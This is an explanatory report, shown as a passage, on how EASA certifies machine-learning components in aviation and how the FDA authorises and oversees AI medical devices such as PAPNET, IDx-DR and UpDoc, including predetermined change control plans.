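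| 0 | The system collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sort recorded images after a flight |
| 1A and 1B | The system helps a person to gather information (1A) or to decide (1B) | Outline the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2A and 2B | The system decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | Steer towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
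| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can override it | Land a drone that a remote operator can take over |
| 3B | The system decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Land a drone without any operator |

An AI Level describes a system's authority, and a criticality level describes the harm its failure could do. The two often rise together, but not always. A Level 1 display that outlines a taxiway instead of the runway could mislead a pilot at a critical moment, even though the pilot makes every decision. A Level 2 system that adjusts cabin lighting has more authority but could do almost no harm. EASA therefore uses both grades to decide how much evidence to demand. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

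EASA began its guidance with Level 1 because it expected Level 1 products first. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until around 2050. On that timetable, the agency has drafted its Level 3 guidance about a decade or more before it is needed. Developers have a long time to prepare, but EASA has to guess at technology that nobody has yet submitted for approval.

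### The W-shaped process for a runway detector

EASA uses learning assurance in place of the evidence that developers cannot produce for a neural network. It consists of planned activities meant to show that developers found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well on new inputs. Cima and colleagues describe these activities as a W. The outer arms form the conventional V, which runs from system requirements down to implementation and back up through testing, and the steps for data and learning form the middle.

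For example, a Level 1 runway detector for a small aeroplane could use a camera in the nose to film the approach, a neural network to locate the runway's corners in each image, and a display to outline the runway for the pilot. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Engineers begin with the system requirements and the operational design domain. They might limit the detector to paved runways at least 800 metres long, in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres and a normal angle of descent. Each limit determines which images they must collect and when the system should warn that it is outside its domain. Applicants can largely choose how detailed to make these limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a systematic procedure to a collision-avoidance system and produced a more detailed domain than earlier definitions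 for the same use.

The next step is data management, in which engineers collect and label images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. Suppose they distinguish four times of day, five bands of visibility, three runway surfaces and four seasons. That makes 240 combinations, and 50 approaches for each would mean 12,000 flights. Even then, the data may miss situations that the engineers did not think of, such as a closed runway with construction vehicles on it or a wet taxiway that shines like a runway in low sun.

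EASA wants applicants to define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and to check the data against those requirements. They must also record every step from the raw images to each version of the model. These records partly replace traceability by letting an auditor find out which images went into a version that misread a runway.

Before training, the developers fix the measures of success, the candidate network designs, the method for choosing between them, and the hardware and software. They then train candidates repeatedly, compare them on the validation images and keep the best one. If an applicant wants EASA to rely on the training process, it must qualify the training tools. EASA prefers to rely on that process as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model. This brings it closer to the FAA, which also prefers testing a finished model to auditing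 its development.

The developers now run the chosen model on the test images, which played no part in training. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the ones it has been measured on. For a test set, there is a simple bound. If the model errs on a share *ê* of *n* independent test images, then with probability 1 − *δ* its true error rate on images drawn in the same way is at most

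*ê* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that errs on 3% of the test images has a true error rate below about 4.2%. This calculation requires the images to be independent, as they would be if each came from a separate approach. Frames from only a few approaches do not meet this condition, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and, at 30 images a second, 10,000 frames amount to less than six minutes of video.

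Developers can also weaken the bound by reusing the test set. If they test 100 models and keep the one with the lowest error, ln(1/*δ*) becomes ln(100/*δ*) and the margin rises to about 1.9 points. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the same test set.

A bound calculated from the training images would remove the need for a separate test set, but modern networks are so large that a useful one is hard to obtain. The simplest method, which gives larger margins than more refined theories, allows for every network that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin comes to 330 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

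EASA knew that applicants did not yet have a practical way to produce the evidence it was asking for. It commissioned the MLEAP research project, carried out by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, to find ways to guarantee generalisation, robustness and data completeness. According to EASA, the project tested its methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection in maintenance. Its final report appeared in May 2024, more than two years after the first concept paper set the objectives.

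After the tests, engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer. They may round each 32-bit weight to one of 256 values, which cuts the memory for a million weights from 4 megabytes to 1. The rounding shifts the network's outputs slightly, so its estimate of a runway corner's position may move by a few pixels. EASA wants applicants to document every such change and show that it does not degrade performance.

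Engineers then repeat the performance tests on the target hardware and make the usual checks on memory and speed, since a detector that receives 30 images a second has 33 milliseconds to process each one. If they later replace the processor, they must work out which evidence they need to produce again. A separate verification of the data and the learning process confirms that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements. The last step is conventional testing of the whole system against its requirements.

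A 4% error rate per image is still far from what aviation requires. At DAL C, the function may fail at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, so the rest of the system has to keep most of the network's errors from causing a failure. One method is to track the runway across frames, since several wrong frames in a row are less likely than one. But errors are correlated, because sun that blinds the camera in one frame will usually blind it in the next. Five wrong frames in a row would therefore be more common than the one in 10 million sequences expected if errors were independent. For this reason, Cima and colleagues combine tracking with runtime monitors that detect when an image does not resemble the development data.

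EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough insight and recorded data to work out why the network failed, and pilots need to know how far to trust the outline on the display. A heatmap of the pixels that most influenced an output may help engineers, but it does not prove that the network will use the right pixels next time. When such methods leave too much unexplained, EASA expects the applicant to add a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup, according to Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*.

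### Offline learning and a ceiling at DAL C

EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known answers. It does not allow them to keep learning in service. Operators must monitor performance, and developers may change a model only through a controlled, documented process. For now, EASA refuses any learned component at DAL A or B. Like the FAA, it does not relax its requirements when the network is only a small part of a larger system.

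The ceiling would allow the runway display if its failure conditions were no worse than major, but it would rule out a network that an airliner depends on to land in fog. Testing could not easily provide the missing assurance, since demonstrating that a system meets the limit for hazardous failures would take about 30 million failure-free hours.

However, a uniform limit treats very different networks alike, including the small numerical ones that Cofer would consider even for Level A. EASA studied mathematical proof methods with Collins in a joint report from April 2023, and it could have made an exception for networks that engineers can analyse completely. The case for a single limit is that nobody has operating experience with certified networks, and that the first exception would need an accepted standard of proof. EASA intends to revisit the limit as methods improve.

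### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives set out what applicants need to show, but applicants also need an agreed way to show it. ED-324/ARP6983 would provide one for machine learning, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee drafting it was formed in 2019 and has members from industry, universities and the regulators. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the draft's scope as of August 2025. The first issue covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control. It applies only to static models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C or its air traffic equivalents.

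The standard adds a layer between the system and its software, made up of machine learning constituents. Each constituent groups one or more models with the data processing they need to run. Engineers develop it by the W-shaped process, then implement it under DO-178C and the corresponding hardware standard, which are unchanged. For the runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and rescales each image. The committee concluded that engineers have to assemble the parts before checking whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, because they cannot check this item by item.

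Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus, has not agreed on initial guidance for DAL A and B, but they do not describe each side's position. SAE and EUROCAE describe the limit at DAL C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. In the research on DO-178C, conventional methods also reach only as far as DAL C, and there is no accepted substitute for the evidence missing at A and B.

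The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but it had not appeared as of early December. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the page showed the same status on 2 October. Supporting material with worked use cases, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, have target dates in mid-2027.

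EASA is mainly concerned about this timing, because its own rulemaking needs the standard. It will recognise the standard only if the document continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, covers the whole path from the model to its installation, and reflects practice across a wide range of companies. The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on development processes. If either agency declined to recognise the standard, manufacturers would still bear the cost of satisfying each separately.

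The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is treating in separate reports. EASA's framework includes human factors and ethics as well as learning assurance. If ED-324 is published, an applicant could follow it completely and still have to agree with EASA on how to show that pilots will understand the runway display.

### Special conditions while the rules are unfinished

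EASA has not made applicants wait for the final rules, but has issued a special condition, SC-AI-01, titled "Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems". Monzon Diaz explains that it supplements two paragraphs of the certification specifications for small aeroplanes, which do not adequately cover systems with machine learning. Applicants under the special condition must follow the concept paper's Level 1 guidance, so a document that EASA describes as non-definitive becomes a requirement for a particular project.

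According to the second version of its roadmap, EASA was already using its concept papers in this way in 2023. By September 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, several aircraft and equipment manufacturers had applied, and the industry expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In the *Aviation Week* article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun alerting as the likely first use, followed by traffic detection. An overrun alert warns pilots that they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

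EASA does not appear to have approved any machine learning system by December 2026. Its September 2026 conference paper lists its recent work on AI and describes possible uses in cockpits and control towers, but names no approved product. Equipment approvals attract less attention than new aircraft, so a minor one could have gone unnoticed, but EASA would have had good reason to mention its first approval.

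The delay is hard to blame on EASA's decision to write guidance before approving systems, because the FAA has apparently not certified PilotEye either, and its agreement with Collins concerned a much easier function. EASA's published guidance also lets a company compare its data and tests with the objectives before it applies, which a private issue paper does not. Companies still cannot see a worked example that EASA has accepted. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for consolidating the framework, so companies that apply before it ends will have to settle the details with EASA project by project.

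## United States medical devices: approval by measured clinical performance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has authorised more than 1,600 products that contain AI, while aviation regulators are still working through their first applications. The FDA used rules that predate modern machine learning. It mainly asks how well a device does a stated job for stated patients, and a clinical study can measure that for a neural network much as it can for a blood test.

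### Three routes to market

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without a review. Class II covers moderate risks, and class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them. A device that needs a review normally takes one of three routes.

| Route | Devices that use it | What the maker must show | Example with a learned component |
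|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | Its own evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use | PAPNET, 1995 |
| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | That general rules, plus "special controls" written for the new type, make it safe and effective | IDx-DR, 2018 |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | Substantial equivalence to a predicate device | AEYE-DS, 2022 |

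The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

All three routes depend on the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device does, for which patients, and who will use it. This statement partly serves the purpose of an operational design domain in aviation, and a maker that claims a narrow use needs evidence only for that use. The same rules also cover hip implants and glucose meters, so they cannot depend on a development process that only software has. Doctors had agreed how to measure the performance of diagnostic tests long before machine learning. They use sensitivity, the share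 of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

The FDA does examine software. *IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary for that product, lists requirements, design specifications, a hazard analysis and traceability records among the documents the maker supplied. All of these would be familiar to an avionics company. But the documents could not show that the networks recognise disease, and the FDA relied on a clinical trial for that.

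### PAPNET: a neural network in 1995

Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, built PAPNET to recheck Pap smears, the samples of cervical cells that laboratories examine for signs of cancer. Each slide holds thousands of cells, and the person who screens it may miss the few abnormal ones. *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, by Koss, Sherman and colleagues, describes PAPNET as an interactive instrument that uses a neural network. PAPNET flagged suspicious cells on slides that a person had already passed as negative, and a person then made the decision.

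The FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (July 1994) set out the evidence the agency wanted from makers. Neuromedical Systems applied for approval of its PAPNET system that September. According to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*, its trial covered 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients at 10 laboratories. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported that the FDA's advisory committee voted unanimously in favour in August 1995, and the agency approved the system on 8 November. The FDA's notice, *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), limits PAPNET to rescreening negative smears, in addition to a laboratory's standard quality checks.

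A year later, after a study of more than 16,000 patients, the FDA let the company make a stronger claim. According to the Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the claim was that PAPNET could be expected to find at least 7.1 times as many false negatives as people re-examining the same number of smears by hand. This compares how many missed cases each method finds, so it would mean the same if hand-written code had picked out the cells. PAPNET's risk was also limited because a person had already read every slide and the system could not cancel a positive result. The FDA recorded the approval's withdrawal in 2009.

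### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of the vision loss, but fewer than half of American patients have the recommended eye examinations. The Iowa company IDx designed IDx-DR for the clinics where these patients already see a doctor. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, without a clinician interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist.

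In most of the system, neural networks look for particular signs of damage, such as bleeding, and a separately trained algorithm combines their results. FDA rules describe this type of device as having an "adaptive algorithm", but the model is static, and IDx had to freeze the system before the trial. A contractor also kept the company from accessing the software and the results until the trial ended.

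*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial's design and results. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints and statistics. In 2017, researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care clinics. Partway through, they began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure they had enough cases of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training.

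The researchers judged each answer against a much more demanding reference standard. Certified photographers took wide stereoscopic photographs and a scan that shows swelling inside the retina. Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, who did not see the software's answers, graded the photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority decided. A patient counted as having the disease if the worse eye reached level 35 on the scale or had swelling at the centre of the retina.

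The 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p̂* measured on *n* people is approximately

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

For sensitivity, *p̂* is 173/198 and the margin is 4.6 percentage points.

| Measure | Correct answers | Result | 95% interval from the counts | Value the trial had to rule out | Performance goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 82.7–92.0% | 75% | 85% |
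| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 87.1–91.9% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues used a regression model, which gave similar intervals of 81.8–91.2% for sensitivity and 88.3–92.7% for specificity. They write that the system exceeded its goals. Its measured results did, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% goal, so the trial does not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. Five more missed patients would have brought the measured sensitivity just below 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, which it clearly did.

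The counts also exclude 73 people who completed the procedures. The software could not use the images of 33 of them, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 counted as misses, sensitivity would be 173/208, or 83.2%, though the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer such patients. Another 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would have been 80.7% even if the software had been wrong about all of them.

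A laboratory test of an almost identical system had found a sensitivity of 97%. In that test, experts judged the same images that the software analyzed, so the software was not penalized for missing damage outside the frame. The trial also used photographs taken by novices instead of a prepared collection. The ten-point drop in sensitivity is a strong reason to test a device where people will use it.

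The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the trial, 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 48% of positive results correct.

### Why one miss in eight was acceptable

IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, or about one in eight, a failure rate far too high for an aircraft system. The FDA accepted this rate because it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what the first one missed, and a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that patients should have anyway. The missed cases were also mostly less serious, since the system flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose sight the disease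 threatened. Abràmoff and colleagues add that in three earlier studies using the same severity scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes in the usual way detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

A trial can also test this target. If a device's true miss rate were 25%, it would have about a 4% chance of detecting 11 cases in a row, so 11 detections without a miss would rule out that rate at 95% confidence. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for major failures takes 300,000 failure-free hours. Black-box testing therefore works in medicine for the functions the FDA has mostly reviewed, where the device errs often but each error does limited harm.

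The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, three months after receiving it. The authorisation covers one camera model, adults without a previous diagnosis, and one yes-or-no answer. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that doctors in Germany have used a version that sorts patients into four grades. An American authorisation covers a specific claim, and a company needs new evidence to make another claim with the same networks.

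### How one decision becomes a predicate

A De Novo decision authorises a product and also creates a type of device. The FDA added the category "retinal diagnostic software device" to the federal regulations (eCFR) as section 886.1100, in class II. Later makers of similar software can therefore use the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as their predicate, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains. According to Innolitics, AEYE Health received clearance in this category in November 2022 for software with the same purpose and camera as IDx-DR.

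The special controls apply the lessons of the first review to every later product. Makers must measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, and test how results vary between operators and cameras. They must also train users and state which technical changes could affect safety, a forerunner of today's predetermined change control plans. AEYE Health had to produce its own clinical evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of the company's system with more than 1,200 patients.

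Anyone can read the FDA's special controls and the summary of its IDx-DR decision, which makes precedent more useful than it is under the FAA's private issue papers. The controls set no minimum sensitivity, however, so an applicant has to infer from earlier decisions what result will be good enough.

The FDA can also move an existing type of device to an easier route to market. In March, the FDA (2026) reclassified optical devices for detecting melanoma from class III to class II. New makers can now seek 510(k) clearance instead of the premarket approval that the first makers needed.

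### What the FDA's list shows

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. At the end of 2025 it had 1,451 entries, of which 1,104 (76%) were in radiology.

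A study by Siontis and colleagues, described by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, covers the 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Of these, 877 (97%) came through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, leaving 4 for premarket approval. Radiology had 77% of the devices, cardiology 10% and neurology 3%. 510(k) has remained the main route since then. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorisations for the quarter, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

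The FDA's long list therefore consists mostly of class II devices. Many of them help a radiologist who also looks at the image, and very few are in the class for devices that could do the most harm. Radiology also has digital images in standard formats and many older software products that can serve as predicates. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study that found growth concentrated in image-rich specialties, with little in many others that treat large numbers of patients. The total of 1,614 shows that the FDA readily accepts learned components at moderate risk, but it is little evidence of how the agency would treat one that controls a life-supporting machine.

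### How much evidence stands behind a clearance

IDx-DR had a prospective trial at 10 sites, in which researchers enrolled patients before testing them. Most devices on the list appear to have much less clinical evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of each device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small and uniform groups of patients.

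Lunde's method counts only public evidence, so it would miss test results that a maker gave the FDA but never registered or published. However, in almost a quarter of the FDA submissions that Siontis and colleagues examined, the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study.

Lunde attributes the gap partly to money and partly to the 510(k) route, because a maker that can point to a predicate has less reason to run an expensive trial. Long chains of predicates make this worse, because small losses in performance can add up. Suppose the FDA treats a device as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. Starting from a device with 87% sensitivity, five generations could then lead to one with 77%. Requiring every maker to measure performance, as the retinal controls do, makes such a decline visible but does not rule it out.

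A device's technology and purpose can also change over time. Twelve of the clearances that Innolitics counted in the second quarter of 2026 were Special 510(k)s, a shorter procedure for makers that modify their own devices. Some of these modifications affected the model's outputs or the patients it could serve. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but a study of the original device no longer describes the product on sale.

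Recalls cannot be relied on to correct a weak review, because they mostly reveal failures that users notice, such as a crash or a result attached to the wrong patient. If the IDx-DR software screened 1,000 patients with retinopathy like those in its trial, it would give about 126 of them a false all-clear. Neither patient nor doctor would see anything wrong, so nobody would report a fault. A device that has never had a clinical test also has no baseline for detecting a fall in its accuracy.

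The FDA says that every listed device met the requirements that applied to it. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency adds that its review considers whether the studies were diverse enough for the device's intended use. The law also requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its questions. For software that measures the size of an organ on a scan, a comparison with experts on stored images may well be enough, and a trial that tracks deaths or readmissions would be disproportionate.

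Manufacturers stress the harm delay can cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. These are good arguments against requiring an outcome trial for every product, but they don't justify skipping clinical testing, particularly after the laboratory result for IDx-DR overstated its performance by ten points.

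### Devices built on language models

IDx-DR gives one of two answers, so researchers can count how often it is right. A large language model can produce any text, and there is no single reference standard for judging a conversation. The FDA has so far authorised very few devices that depend on large language models.

UpDoc, which helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to be the first FDA-cleared software in which patients talk to a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the 510(k) clearance to 23 December 2025, six months before UpDoc's maker announced it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the model conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA put the product in the same category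 as drug dose calculators.

The separation is incomplete, however, because the conversational part also records blood glucose readings, meals and symptoms, according to IntuitionLabs. If it recorded a reading of 80 as 180, the algorithm could work correctly and still give the wrong dose. UpDoc also shows how much a device can differ from its predicate, since a dose calculator does not normally hold a conversation.

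Nobody can count the devices with language models from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, though the agency planned to identify them in a future update and encouraged makers to mention the models in their summaries. More such devices are coming. In November 2026, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the FDA gave breakthrough designation to software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers but does not authorise a sale.

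The agency is still deciding how to judge these devices. On 18 August the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a risk grid that rates how independently a function acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. EASA also rates these two things separately, using AI Levels for independence and criticality levels for harm.

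The paper also suggests a competency-based approach, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to how doctors are assessed. An exam samples a doctor's knowledge, and the profession then trusts the doctor with cases the exam did not include. That trust depends on years of supervised practice and on similarities between human minds, so passing an exam may predict less about a model. The paper raises the idea of master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The model's developer could use such a file to give the FDA confidential details that the device maker does not have.

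*Regulating a Moving Target*, on the FDA Law Blog, points out that the paper is not guidance and that some of its ideas for monitoring devices after sale may need new legal powers. The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but wants the FDA to refine it.

The FDA is also letting a few products reach patients before the usual review. In July it named the glucose monitor maker Dexcom as the first participant in a pilot called TEMPO (FDA, 2026). Reuter's *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (2026) explains that selected devices are exempt from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data on real use through Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices*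 (2026), a news digest, names three more companies, Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, and reports criticism that participants largely define their own safety limits. The pilot reverses the order that IDx-DR followed. Data on real use can reveal problems that a small trial misses, but only if someone compares the device's answers with a reliable reference, as the reading centre did for IDx-DR.

### Software that the FDA does not review

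Some medical software never needs any of the three routes. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from a sensor.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not advise patients directly.
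- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Radiology software fills the FDA's list because the first condition rules out the exemption for any program that reads a scan. A language model that reads the radiologist's written report might qualify. The fourth condition is the hardest for a learned component to meet. A language model can give reasons for its advice, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice, so a doctor cannot check the model by judging whether they are plausible.

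In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the conditions strictly. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the guidance's limits had no basis in the statute. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. The FDA now does not intend to apply its device rules to software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, though the law may still count it as a device.

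The new version also stops considering how urgent a decision is and how likely a professional is to follow the software without thinking, which researchers call automation bias (JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*). The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

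In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter gives the example of a tool that predicts a patient's risk from data such as blood pressure and a blood test, which the FDA would previously have regulated. Lotter sees benefits in the change but warns that a model may give a wrong recommendation that the professional does not catch. For exempt tools, no regulator checks how often that happens before sale. A company could use the same language model in one product for patients and another for doctors, and would be certain to have to show the FDA how well it works only for the patient product.

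## Changing an approved model: the FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA authorises one version of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency expects the device to stay largely unchanged afterwards. A maker that wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new 510(k) clearance or, for a class III device, a supplement to its original application. This process suits a hip implant, which a maker may redesign every few years, better than diagnostic software, whose maker could retrain its network every month.

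Makers can avoid the paperwork by never updating the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of similar rules in the European Union, says that cost and documentation often lead makers to do this. But patients, equipment and clinical practice change, so an unchanged model can become less accurate, which specialists call drift.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

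In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a predetermined change control plan. A maker would describe future changes, and how it would test them, in its original submission. If the FDA authorised the plan along with the device, the maker could later make those changes without another submission. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, notes that the agency accepted such plans for some time before it had explicit authority.

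Congress gave the FDA authority to approve predetermined change control plans on 29 December 2022, in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. The law covers all devices, whether or not they contain AI. The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an inadequate device authorised by promising to improve it. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for each change and require the maker to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

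The law also prevents a version updated under a plan from serving as a predicate until the FDA clears that version in a later submission. Suppose a maker's update lowers its device's sensitivity from 87% to 86%, within the limits of its plan. A competitor can use the originally authorised 87% version as a predicate, but not the 86% version.

The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It issued another version on 18 August 2025 (summarised in Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). According to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 version had taken its definition of AI from one of Biden's executive orders. In the 2025 version,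 the FDA still asks for a plan in three parts. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, adopted the same structure for medical software in August 2026.

### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and improving results for a group within the original patient population. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

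The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. The maker explains how it will collect new cases, who will establish the right answers for them, and how it will keep test cases away from developers. It identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift. It fixes the performance measures, statistical methods and acceptance thresholds in advance. It also explains how it will install updates, inform users and monitor results, and the FDA suggests that makers consider when they would return to an earlier version.

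The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original limits the total loss in performance, because small losses could otherwise add up from update to update, as they can along a chain of predicates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this gradual decline under the name "bio-creep".

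The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, since two improvements can interfere with each other. Retraining a model on images from a new scanner, for example, may make it less accurate on images from an old one. If the maker and the FDA cannot resolve problems with a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

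### A classifier and a new X-ray machine

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up a radiologist's queue. Its maker has tested it with particular X-ray machines and has a plan for adding others and retraining the model. The FDA gives no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the original software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The plan sets a minimum image resolution for new machines. On images from a new machine, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity must lie entirely above 85%. On images from the old machines, neither measure may be more than two percentage points worse than in the original version. Three radiologists judge the position of each tube by majority vote.

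The maker collects images from 12 hospitals that use the new machine. It trains the model on images from eight and keeps those from the other four for testing. Dividing the images by hospital is safer than dividing them at random, since images from one hospital share staff, settings and patients. The developers have no access to the test images, 400 of which show a misplaced tube and 400 a correctly placed one.

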